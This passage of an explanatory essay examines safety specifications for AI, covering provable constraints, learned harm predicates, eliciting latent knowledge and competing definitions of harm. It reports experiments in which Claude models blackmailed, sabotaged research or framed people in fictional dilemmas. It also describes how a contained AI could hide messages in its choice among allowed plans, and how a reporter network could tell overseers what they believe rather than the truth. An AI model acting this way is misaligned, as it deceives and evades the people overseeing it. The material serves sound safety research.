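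Dalrymple concedes that the absence of a catastrophe is "still hard to specify", but thinks the difficulty lies mostly in connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms that an AI system can affect. "Clean water", for instance, has to become a list of substances and permitted concentrations. Dalrymple hopes that AI systems of about human ability can do much of this work, and expects the result to last because physical phenomena will stay the same even if AI changes the world dramatically.

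The plan is meant to buy time. Dalrymple would not object to the charge that it avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. In the long run, people would still need something like machines that learn human values. It is less clear how long a partial specification would have to hold. In 2022, Dalrymple suggested that the coalition running the system might set a time limit of some number of decades. By April 2023, Kolly and Segerie described Dalrymple as optimistic about rules that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution, and warned that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. A planner would have far fewer opportunities to exploit gaps in a rule that must last a month than in one that must last decades.

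### Regions to reach and regions to avoid

Nora Ammann applies the same reasoning on a smaller scale in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Critics had said that nobody could write good enough safety specifications. Ammann replies that a specification will often just mark which parts of the state space a system must not enter, and that these depend on the context. For an electrical grid, the forbidden region might be every state in which the frequency is below 49.5 or above 50.5 hertz. Engineers choose those limits because blackouts hurt people, but the specification only has to state the frequencies.

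A separate specification states what the system should achieve, such as meeting demand at low cost. Combining the two gives a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a goal region without passing through a forbidden one. The goal can be arbitrarily crude, because the prohibition does not depend on it.

A "reach-avoid supermartingale", which Dalrymple lists among the certificates a verifier could check, can prove that a system solves such a problem. It is a function that gives every state a score of zero or more. Suppose the score is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 everywhere in the forbidden region. Suppose also that the score falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the goal or a score of 100. The average score then never rises above 1. If the system had more than a 1% chance of entering the forbidden region, those cases alone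 would push the average above 1, so the chance is at most 1%. Since the score cannot go below zero, it cannot keep falling forever, so the system reaches the goal with a probability of at least 99%.

Finding a suitable function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the UK programme, Ammann proposes that AI systems search for the function and a small, trusted program check it. The AI systems need not be trustworthy, because a bad function would fail the check. There is no such check for the forbidden region, which people have to define and the proof takes as given.

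### Recoverable instead of safe

Ammann also describes a design that requires even less of the specification. The "black-box simplex" architecture pairs an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, with a simpler baseline controller. The verifier only has to show that the system stays in *recoverable* states, from which the baseline controller could still bring it back to a safe course. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller always keeps the system safe.

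The warehouse robot already works on this principle, with braking as its baseline controller. Suppose it is travelling at 2 metres per second, 3.2 metres from the ring around a worker, and the advanced controller commands acceleration for the next tenth of a second. In the worst case, the worker walks straight towards the robot and the gap shrinks to about 2.85 metres. The robot would then be moving at 2.1 metres per second and need a gap of 2.68 metres to stop in time, so the state is still recoverable and the robot may accelerate. If the advanced controller commands acceleration again a tenth of a second later, the gap could shrink to 2.48 metres when the robot would need 2.86, so the baseline controller takes over and brakes while there is still room.

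Each check covers only the next step or two, but if the robot starts in a recoverable state and every check keeps it in one, it stays recoverable for as long as it runs. Ammann uses this argument to answer Dickson's complaint that proofs about the physical world might hold only for short periods, since short periods are enough for the advanced controller.

Ammann concludes that engineers don't necessarily need to specify "some holistic notion of safety". That seems right, but "recoverable" means able to return to a safe course, so someone still has to define a safe course. They can pick one that is plainly safe and leave everything else unclassified. Even this takes some care, because parking a robot looks plainly safe but is dangerous if it stops in front of a forklift.

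The design also requires some way to return to safety. A self-driving car can usually pull over, and Dalrymple and colleagues would give its backup system a more restricted specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings, for use in situations the car wasn't designed for. There is no comparable fallback once a person has read a manipulative message.

Ammann largely accepts that limit, and excludes chatbots because natural language is such an open domain. The approach is also poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless individual differences average out. For example, the total electricity use of a million households at six in the evening is fairly predictable, even though nobody can predict when one of them will put the kettle on. These exclusions cover much of what people now use AI for, and Ammann hopes to compensate by using the same process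 to produce many narrow applications.

Ammann says the approach does not try to solve agent foundations, which follows from its purpose. Ammann describes it as safety engineering for AI of roughly human ability or somewhat beyond, a way to contain such a system and still get useful answers from it. It leaves the system's goals and thoughts alone, so a theory of what agents are would be useful only if the containment depended on it.

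A contained system's specification might depend on unresolved concepts such as harm if the system could do harm merely by choosing among the answers that the specification allows. A system that can pick any of 1,024 acceptable plans can hide ten bits of information in its choice, and over many plans that could add up to a message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where many answers are acceptable, engineers could instead put an upper bound on the entropy of the choice, without having to know what the hidden message was.

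### Narrow properties and whole systems

In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, a sceptical commenter asked whether predicting the variables that matter for safety would be as hard as predicting the world in general, since those variables can depend on almost anything. Joar Skalse, the paper's joint first author, replied that this depends on the specification, and listed some properties that avoid broad concepts. A proof might show that an AI system never copies itself to an external computer, never communicates outside a trusted channel, or never tampers with a particular sensor. Skalse suggested that such proofs might not need a very detailed world model. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under certain assumptions, without modelling the people who use it, and engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate.

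The commenter agreed that specific checks can improve safety, but wanted an interesting case that a newly built world model could handle and existing tools cannot. Skalse offered drug development, where a detailed enough model of the human body might make it possible to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, even if the AI that designed the chemical knew many things that were not in the model. Skalse admitted that nobody has such a model yet, so the example supports the claim that the approach could work in principle more than the claim that it could work soon.

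A proof of a narrow property can also cover less than the property's wording suggests. For example, a proof that a computer cannot communicate over its network cable would not rule out leaks by radio or heat. Even a system that uses only the trusted channel can send a persuasive lie to the person at the other end. Each property blocks one route to harm, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee against harm in general.

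The UK programme has moved towards properties of this kind. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the agency that funds the programme, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. A firewall's specification can refer to packets and connections without mentioning human welfare.

Sometimes a hard concept is needed only to specify a component, and engineers can avoid defining it by specifying the whole system instead. Dalrymple and colleagues take this argument from earlier work by their co-author Sanjit Seshia. A self-driving car contains a neural network that recognises objects in camera images. Nobody can formally define correctness for the network, because that would require a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. But engineers can specify that the car must not hit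 anything.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, plus a little for its reaction time. If the network misclassifies a dog as a fox at 30 metres, or misses the dog at 60 metres but detects it at 40, the car can still stop in time, so the error doesn't matter. If the network detects nothing until 15 metres, the car can't stop before it reaches the dog. The requirement on the whole car therefore determines which of the network's errors matter.

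To verify the car, engineers still have to work out what the network must deliver for the whole car to be safe. Seshia and colleagues propose techniques that infer such conditions automatically, and this has helped with some analyses of driving systems. One such condition might be "report any obstacle by 25 metres", which uses the word "obstacle" but not "pedestrian". But engineers can test whether a real network meets this condition only by comparing its reports with roads and obstacles they can measure independently.

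### Knowing that the allowed states are safe

All of these designs depend on the claim that every state in Q is in S, so they still depend on S. A critic can fairly say that proponents have moved the concept of safety from the formula to the judgment of whoever approved it. If that person doesn't understand harm, the proof establishes only that the system will stay inside a region they mistakenly thought was safe.

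Proponents accept that people have to make this judgement but argue that it is easier than defining safety. Someone defining S must decide every borderline case, whereas someone approving Q need only be right about the cases Q allows, and can choose Q so that those cases are clear. Domain experts can also make the judgement. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for the UK programme, set out to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. It proposed building a tool with which experts who are not mathematicians, in fields such as power grids and epidemics, could write and refine their own models and specifications.

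The 80-decibel limit shows why this answer is often a good one. People can trust the limit because researchers can use hearing tests to compare people's noise exposure with how well they hear afterwards, and set the limit comfortably below the level where damage appears. Researchers need a way to recognise hearing loss, but they don't need a general theory of harm.

Some dangers have no equivalent of a hearing test. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* suggested that AI-generated persuasion might make everyone "effectively insane". The commenter argued that forbidding this would mean telling good arguments from bad ones, which seems to require either a full specification of human values or a solution to some very old problems in philosophy. Dalrymple replied that the powerful system would never get to argue about values, because it could submit only a plan and a proof that the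 plan meets the specification. People would do all the arguing about values earlier, while drafting the specification.

That reply deals with a system that tries to talk its supervisors into something, but not with a plan that manipulates the public once people carry it out. To deal with such plans, Dalrymple relies on a penalty for making the world diverge from its expected course. The world model leaves human behaviour largely open, so that the best way to avoid the penalty is to leave people alone. The commenter asked how Dalrymple would define "divergence", given that any useful plan changes the future in countless small ways. Another participant suggested that a plan the world had already agreed to follow might not need propaganda, but admitted that this didn't directly answer the question.

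For mistakes that people could find by looking harder, Dalrymple proposes AI assistants that search for courses of events that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly disapprove of. Each one they find is a reason to tighten the specification. This is much better than checking random samples. If reviewers looked at 3,000 random plans and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one allowed plan in a thousand was dangerous, and a strong planner could easily find rarer dangerous plans. People can also read the specification, even if it is long. Dalrymple points out that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of code at Google.

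Ammann acknowledges in the 2026 plan that as AI takes over proving things, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann also argues that most approaches to AI safety have a gap between what people intend and what they specify, but that with this one everybody can at least read the specification and object to it. This is an advantage over a system whose rules are buried in its training, although it helps only with errors that a reader can notice.

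Dalrymple expects that if any of the plan's hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for the verifier, since the project stops if nobody can find a proof. It also holds for the specification if people search for a sufficient set of features and find none. But they might instead find a set that looks sufficient and isn't, in which case the proof would succeed without revealing the mistake.

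Whether people catch such a mistake depends on how hard they search for it compared with the planner. Dalrymple wants the assistants that help draft the specification to be no smarter than humans, so that they cannot manipulate the people they assist. The planner that later works within the specification may be far more capable. People and their assistants would then have to find every loophole that the planner could use, which they can do only if the rule has very few.

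## The case for learning the concepts instead of defining them

People can recognise far more dangers than they can write down. Mitsch and colleagues saw what was wrong with a robot that stops in front of a forklift, although they had never defined harm. Some researchers propose building specifications on this ability. People would label examples, a neural network would learn from the labels, and the specification would refer to the network wherever it needs a word such as "harmed" or "deceived".

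### A network inside the formula

Suppose the warehouse owner accepts that robots will sometimes bump into people, and wants to rule out only the bumps that hurt someone. The robots also send workers messages about where they are heading, and the owner wants these to be honest. The specification could be

for every time t and every worker w: not Harmed(w, t) and not Deceived(w, t).

The words "for every", "and" and "not" are ordinary logic, but each predicate comes from a trained network. For Harmed, nurses might watch recordings of a few thousand bumps and label the ones that caused an injury. The network then learns to score a bump from its speed u, in metres per second, and the robot's weight m, in hundreds of kilograms. A real network would be vastly larger, but a tiny one might compute

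h = max(0, 2u + m − 1)

and count the worker as harmed if h is above 0.5.

The verifier treats h as arithmetic. If the robots slow to at most 0.25 metres per second near people and never weigh more than 80 kilograms, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3. Harmed is therefore false for every bump the world model allows, and the verifier can prove this without information about injuries.

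The proof does not show that the network is right. Suppose an 80-kilogram robot rolls at 0.2 metres per second into a worker standing on a ladder. The network gives a score of 0.2, the same as for a worker on the floor, because it has no input for ladders. The theorem would still be true if the worker fell and broke a wrist.

Retraining the network on ladder accidents helps only if the world model represents ladders too. A language model that judges a written description of simulated events has the same limit, since it cannot take account of anything the description leaves out. Judging whether the worker was deceived requires an even richer world model, which must represent what the worker believed after reading a message as well as where the robot went. Proofs also get harder as networks grow. A network with two inputs is easy to check, but it may not be possible to prove much about one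 large enough to judge ordinary scenes.

### Judgement without definitions

The commenter on *Safety First* who compared survival to a zoo manual also thought that the manual's length might not matter. Rules have to be short only if they must fit into mathematics or software that cannot hold more. Language models have already absorbed terabytes of writing about what people value. Even GPT-4, long since surpassed by newer models, could answer moral questions fairly well and point out undesirable side effects of a plan. The commenter suggested telling a powerful AI not to do anything its language model calls a bad idea, at least not without checking with people first, but did not expect this rule to withstand a determined search for exceptions.

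Medicine has never fully specified harm, but that matters less when a network learns from doctors' decisions. Doctors treat patients without a full specification, and the network might do about as well as they do in cases like those it learned from.

AI systems can also help people work out what they mean. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using narrow systems to find gaps and inconsistencies in a specification by generating surprising implications. Suppose the owner has two drafts, one forbidding bumps above 0.25 metres per second and the other forbidding bumps that leave a bruise. The drafts give different results for a slow bump that knocks someone off a ladder and for a fast bump against a thickly padded jacket. A program could find dozens of such cases in an afternoon. The owner then has to decide only those cases, and each decision also gives the network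 a new label.

A specification with a learned predicate does lose some of the openness that Ammann values in explicit ones. Anyone can read the logic, but to find out what Harmed means, they have to run the network on cases and look at the results.

### Finding out what a model predicts

In *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, Yoshua Bengio describes an AI that keeps track of every plausible theory of the world and refuses any action that some plausible theory predicts will cause major harm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks people who worry about defining harm are mostly worrying about the wrong step. He replied to the proposal that almost all the interesting work lies in finding out whether a theory predicts harm.

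Greenblatt, the sceptical commenter to whom Skalse replied, developed the point in May 2024, when Skalse announced the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues on a forum. People first need access to a predictive model's latent variables, meaning what it represents about the world but does not show in its output. They could then define harm in terms of those variables, but Greenblatt thinks most plans could skip the definition. If people could read from the model that a plan would leave a worker lying under a collapsed shelf, they could reject it without a theory of harm.

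Getting at those variables is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem and describes it as a core difficulty for alignment. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A predictive model forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The model may well represent the theft internally, because that helps it predict the camera images, but its forecast still shows a diamond.

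People could train a second network, called a reporter, to examine the model's internal state and answer whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases where they know the answer. In all of those cases, the truth is the same as what a person would conclude from the camera, so a reporter that gives the truth fits the labels perfectly, and so does one that gives whatever a person would believe. Since both make the labels D equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

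P(truthful | D) / P(human belief | D) = P(truthful) / P(human belief).

A million more labels of the same kind would not change this ratio. Scott Alexander likewise argues in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a 2022 essay for general readers, that training on correct answers does not favor a language model that tells the truth over one that says what the questioner thinks is true.

Harm is a harder case than the diamond. Someone can eventually open the vault and check whether the diamond is there, but Greenblatt's version of the problem includes bad outcomes that take a very long time to appear and that nobody can reliably measure in the meantime.

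Skalse agreed that people would probably have to solve ELK if they trained an opaque model to predict sensor readings and then tried to extract the variables from it, but saw two other options. People could train a model to predict the needed variables directly, so that its output would include a prediction of whether harm would occur. Or people and language models could write a human-readable world model. Greenblatt answered that the directly trained model would have to generalise correctly to unfamiliar cases, and that a readable model with the right variables would count as solving ELK. An online review of AI safety research supports Skalse's view, listing guaranteed-safe AI as notable for not requiring a solution to ELK, though it adds that the approach does require a solution to the problem of ontology.

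Greenblatt's argument weakens the case for defining harm first, but some conceptual work remains because somebody has to know which variables to ask for. "The worker is under the shelf" is easy to identify as one. For manipulation, people would have to decide whether to ask about the listener's beliefs, the speaker's aims or what the listener would have thought after a week's reflection, and deciding that comes close to defining manipulation.

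The ELK report expressed the hope of making significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least of understanding why the problem was hard. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, suggests one reason why asking a model may not be enough. It found that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger volume of processing runs automatically. If a prediction of harm is part of that automatic processing, Claude might leave it out of an honest answer to a question about harm.

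### Several concepts that fit the same labels

Reward learning means inferring what people want from their choices or judgements. Many different reward functions usually fit the same data, and the two reporters are an extreme case of this problem.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless in ordinary use and still causes trouble in a specification. Suppose people look at pairs of accidents and say which is worse, and a network learns a badness score r for each accident. In the standard model of such comparisons, the probability that someone calls A worse than B is

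1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If plan A scores 2 for harm and plan B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person judges A more harmful is about 73%. If the network adds 3 to every score, A gets 5 and B gets 4, and the probability is still 73%. Comparisons alone therefore can't show where on the scale harm begins, however many people make. An AI can pick the least harmful plan without that threshold, but a specification that forbids scores above 0.5 needs it, so people have to label some cases outright as harmful or harmless.

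Even explicit labels can fit several concepts. Skalse mentioned an agent that was trained to collect coins but learned to go right, where the coins had been during training. Similarly, if every injured worker in the recordings was in view of a camera, the labels fit "harmed" and "visibly harmed" equally well.

Another participant in the discussion of *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* pointed out that Bengio's approach offers an answer to this. The AI would learn a range of plausible harm predicates and reject a plan if any of them classed it as harmful. If the range includes the correct predicate, the AI is safe. A former member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where researchers had studied similar ideas for years, explained that an AI that respects all possible harm predicates is safe but completely useless, and that choosing a smaller set that still includes the right one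 seems about as hard as learning the right one directly.

Greenblatt gave a reason to expect paralysis. One predicate that fits the labels quite well is "there is harm whenever a person wouldn't understand what is going on". If this predicate has a probability of 5%, and the AI rejects any plan classed as harmful by predicates with a combined probability above 1%, it will reject every plan that people cannot understand, including the ones they wanted a powerful AI for. Raising the limit to 10% would allow those plans, but if the correct predicate has a probability of 8%, it would also allow plans that are harmful.

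Another commenter thought some paralysis was acceptable, because an AI that freezes in an emergency could still invent useful technology, as long as it isn't put in charge of emergencies such as a burning aeroplane. The commenter was more worried that programmers would keep reducing the system's caution until it started acting.

In practice, people often approximate a range of predicates by training a handful of networks separately and comparing their answers. Greenblatt thinks this captures most of the benefit. But a handful of networks can easily miss a predicate that each is unlikely to learn. If each network has an 8% chance of learning the correct predicate, five networks all miss it about 66% of the time (0.92⁵). A hundred networks would almost never all miss it, but only if the chances are independent.

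Bengio and co-authors later proved bounds on the risk of such cautious rules, assuming an oracle that can already estimate the probability of harm. The forum post announcing the work, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent*, concedes that obtaining the oracle probably involves solving ELK. More recently, Bengio argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people can build trustworthy predictors that, like the laws of physics, have no preference for particular outcomes. Such a predictor would have no motive to lie about harm, but that alone would not determine which of two concepts it had learned, since both fit the labels.

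### How far training carries over

A learned judge must also work in situations unlike its training examples, and some recent experiments are relevant here. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where a model could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

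The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which it had behaved well, with a language model judging which transcripts qualified. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They also tried selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, a network trained to score answers by how much people would like them, which worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for these dilemmas. Most of the safety training at the time was ordinary chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with tools. This is the ladder problem in a real system, because a learned judge was applied to cases its training hardly covered.

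Adding thoughtful ethical reasoning to the transcripts helped much more than improving the verdicts. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly 85 million tokens (word fragments) of these transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues then got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of very different transcripts, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice.

The way the advice was produced is encouraging for learned predicates. Claude Sonnet 4 compared each draft answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of cases with this step and 19% without it. So Claude Sonnet 4, which often behaved badly itself, could apply written principles well enough to produce good training examples. However, the experiment measured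 the effect of those examples, not how often Claude Sonnet 4's judgements were correct.

Success on the test was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour in such dilemmas but not in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Someone who tests a harm predicate on cases that resemble its training data could be misled in the same way.

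In another experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. So some trained values carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues add that the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable, but they have seen no sign of this yet.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether blackmail is wrong. If a specification's harm predicate were sensitive to details like that, a planner could get a harmful plan accepted by changing something trivial.

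Even a very accurate judge can approve dangerous plans. If 2% of all plans are dangerous and the judge catches 99% of those, one in every 5,000 plans is dangerous and still gets through. A planner that searches widely will probably find one, as it did with the poorly filmed aisles. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say that a score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety in all situations.

### Where a learned judge does least damage

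The damage from a network's mistake depends on how the formula uses its output. If the owner requires robots both to keep the half-metre distance and to avoid anything the network classes as harmful, the network can only add restrictions. If it fails to classify approaching a worker on a ladder as harmful, the half-metre rule still keeps the robot away. But if the owner lets robots come closer whenever the network predicts no harm, the same mistake can cause an accident.

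An engineer can therefore add a learned condition to a written one without weakening the proof, though the added condition will reject some useful plans. This works well for collisions, where the written rule already excludes most unsafe plans. Nobody has an equivalent of the half-metre rule for deception or manipulation, so a specification covering those would have to rely on the learned condition alone.

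## Harm and side effects: the choice of comparison

The nurses who label recordings of bumps have to decide whether each bump injured the worker, so they compare the worker's condition with what it would have been without the bump. If a worker limps away from a bump but was already limping that morning, the bump didn't cause the limp. Anyone who defines harm in a formula has to state this comparison explicitly, and the result can depend on it more than on anything else in the formula. Researchers who try to define side effects also have to choose what to compare with. In both cases, the course of events used for comparison is called the baseline.

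### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of two treatments for a disease from which half of patients recover untreated. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both therefore have a recovery rate of 80%, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer A, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

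B does kill some patients who would have recovered untreated. If being fatally allergic to B is independent of whether a patient would have recovered without it, B kills 50% × 20% = 10% of all patients in this way.

No clinical trial can measure that 10%, because each patient gets only one treatment and nobody sees what the other would have done. The figure would be 0% if the allergy affected only patients who were going to die anyway, and 20% if it affected only those who would have recovered, but the trial results would be the same. The results are even consistent with A killing up to 20% of all patients, every one of whom would otherwise have lived. We know that A kills no such patients only because the example stipulates how A works. A specification that limits this kind of harm therefore needs a world model that describes causes, because A and B are indistinguishable in a model that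 only reproduces the observed frequencies.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues start from a common view in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Let a be the action, y its outcome, U(y) how good that outcome is for the person, and a₀ a default action. The harm is

h = Σ P(y\* under a₀ | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)),

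where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. In words, take what actually happened to this person, work out what would probably have happened to them under the default action, and count how much better off they would have been. If they would have been worse off, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit, b. Averaged over patients, the two account for the whole difference between an action and the default:

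E[U | a] − E[U | a₀] = E[b] − E[h].

If survival scores 1, death scores 0 and the default is no treatment, both treatments raise the expected score by 0.3. A does 0.3 of benefit and no harm, while B does 0.4 of benefit and 0.1 of harm. An AI system that maximises expected survival has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues would subtract λ times the harm from each treatment's expected score, where λ expresses how averse to harm the system should be. A then scores 0.8 and B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so A scores higher for any positive λ. An improved B that cured 85% and killed 15% would do 0.075 of harm, and would score higher than A only if λ were below about 0.67.

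Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a statistical model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with λ = 100 the recommended dose fell to 17.3. They found that accepting a 2% smaller average effect could cut the expected harm by 90%.

Aversion to harm is different from general caution. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and refund the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never adds the $10. If it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as though it had caused them. If the default is to leave the investment alone, an assistant that is sufficiently averse to harm adds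 the $10.

Richens and colleagues also prove more generally that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, the world can change so that a system optimising that objective does needless harm, even after retraining. This matters because many specifications, including the features in Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis, score one course of events at a time, whereas counterfactual harm compares two. Dalrymple and colleagues note, however, that a safety specification may include counterfactual queries, which reward functions typically cannot express.

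### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm by asking whether an action caused a bad outcome. Their definition has a default too, but it is a level of well-being, d, instead of an action. An action x with outcome o harms a person if

- u(o) < d, and
- for some alternative action x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

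For an action x to harm a person, it must cause an outcome o that leaves them below the level that counts as normal in the context, when a better outcome o′ was possible. Here x counts as a cause if changing it to x′ in the causal model results in o′, possibly with some other facts held fixed as they actually were. *Strict* harm also requires that x′, with nothing held fixed, would not have led to an outcome worse than o.

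Halpern also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose first appendix sketches this definition as a way to put harm into a specification. The sketch reduces the test for causation to what would have happened if the system had done x′, without holding anything fixed. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "an appealing starting point" and say that implementing it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

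Part of the challenge is computational, because a verifier has to search through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that this search is intractable in general, but they expect the causal models people use for harm to have only a few variables with a few values each. Richens and colleagues reply that even their aripiprazole model, which is far simpler than a real clinical decision, has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

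Using the causal definition, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate in *Quantifying Harm* (2022, expanded in 2026) that A harms 16% of patients and B harms 20%, whereas the definition used by Richens and colleagues gives 0% and 10%. The 16% are patients A fails to save who would have survived on B, which is four out of five of the 20% who die on A. B kills 20% of patients. Most of them would have lived on A, but 4% of all patients would have died of the disease whatever the doctor did. The causal definition still counts these patients as harmed because B killed them before the disease could.

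### Harms that would have happened anyway

That 4% is an example of pre-emption, a well-known problem for counterfactual definitions. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone near two camps, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone misidentifies the refugee camp as the rebel camp and bombs it. The refugees would have died anyway, so compared with doing nothing, the drone has done no harm.

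Almost everyone would say that the drone has harmed the refugees. The causal definition gives this answer because it lets us hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill anyone. If the drone had not bombed the camp and the rebels still had not attacked, the refugees would have lived. The simplified sketch in the guaranteed-safe AI paper lacks this step, so it would certify the bombing as harmless if neither of the drone's options would have saved the refugees.

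Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a second version of their formula, which ignores effects that pass through other people's behaviour. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever chooses which effects to ignore can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues think the choice is unavoidable, and use two cases to show why. In one, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking two. In the other, Bob's captor is about to torture him to death, and someone too far away to rescue him shoots him so that he dies quickly. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say the thief harmed Bob and the shooter, all things considered, did not.

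They also have a counterexample to the causal definition. A soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer didn't. The soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue attempt would have saved him, so by the causal definition the officer harmed him. Even the stricter version gives this result, since the soldier ends up no worse off if the officer tries.

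The dispute is partly about words, but a specification writer can't avoid it. An AI system that works among people and other machines will often do things that someone else would have done a moment later. Suppose two controllers on a power grid each overload the same line, and either overload alone would trip it. The line trips, yet each controller can have a valid proof that, given what the other does, doing nothing would not have prevented the trip.

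### Failing to help

Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions can give this answer with a suitable default. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to keep the clubs, while for Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is Robin's well-being without them.

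The defaults come from social expectations, not from the causal model. Beckers and colleagues compare a diner who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with one who leaves no tip in a European country where nobody expects one. The actions, outcomes and utilities can be the same in both cases, but only the American waiter has a claim to the money, so the default includes a tip only in the United States.

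Measuring harm against a default level of well-being causes problems when several people affect the same person. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The robbery should count as harm by Eve, so the default has to be above Bob's well-being afterwards. But then Alice's decision also counts as harm, because giving Bob the clubs would have prevented the robbery. If harm is measured against default actions instead, Alice and Eve can have separate defaults, and only Eve counts as having harmed Bob.

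The choice of default determines how much the warehouse robot's owner is asking for. Suppose a worker strains their back lifting a crate that the robot could have lifted. If the default is an uninjured worker, the robot harmed them, and a proof that it never harms anyone would have to show that it prevents every injury it can. If the default is a robot parked in its bay, the proof only has to show that the robot doesn't make things worse. That is much easier, though it would be a strange standard in a hospital or a lifeboat.

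### The choice of default

The counterfactual formula measures an action's harm by comparing it with a default action, so the default itself can never count as harmful. Beckers and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because a doctor who follows the guidelines still harms a patient who has a rare, terrible reaction to the medicine, even if following the guidelines is the obvious default. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, like the control group in a trial, and isn't meant to be the right thing to do. One can choose "no treatment" as the default to ask what the medicine did, or "the guidelines" to ask whether the doctor was negligent.

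That answer is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to whoever chooses. These are the percentages of patients who die but would have lived under the default, on the same assumptions as before:

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: A | Default: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment A | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment B | 10% | 16% | 0% |

If the default is no treatment, A is better than B, and withholding treatment counts as harmless even though half the patients die. If the default is A, withholding treatment is the most harmful choice. People who agree on the causal model and on how bad death is can therefore still disagree about every row of the table.

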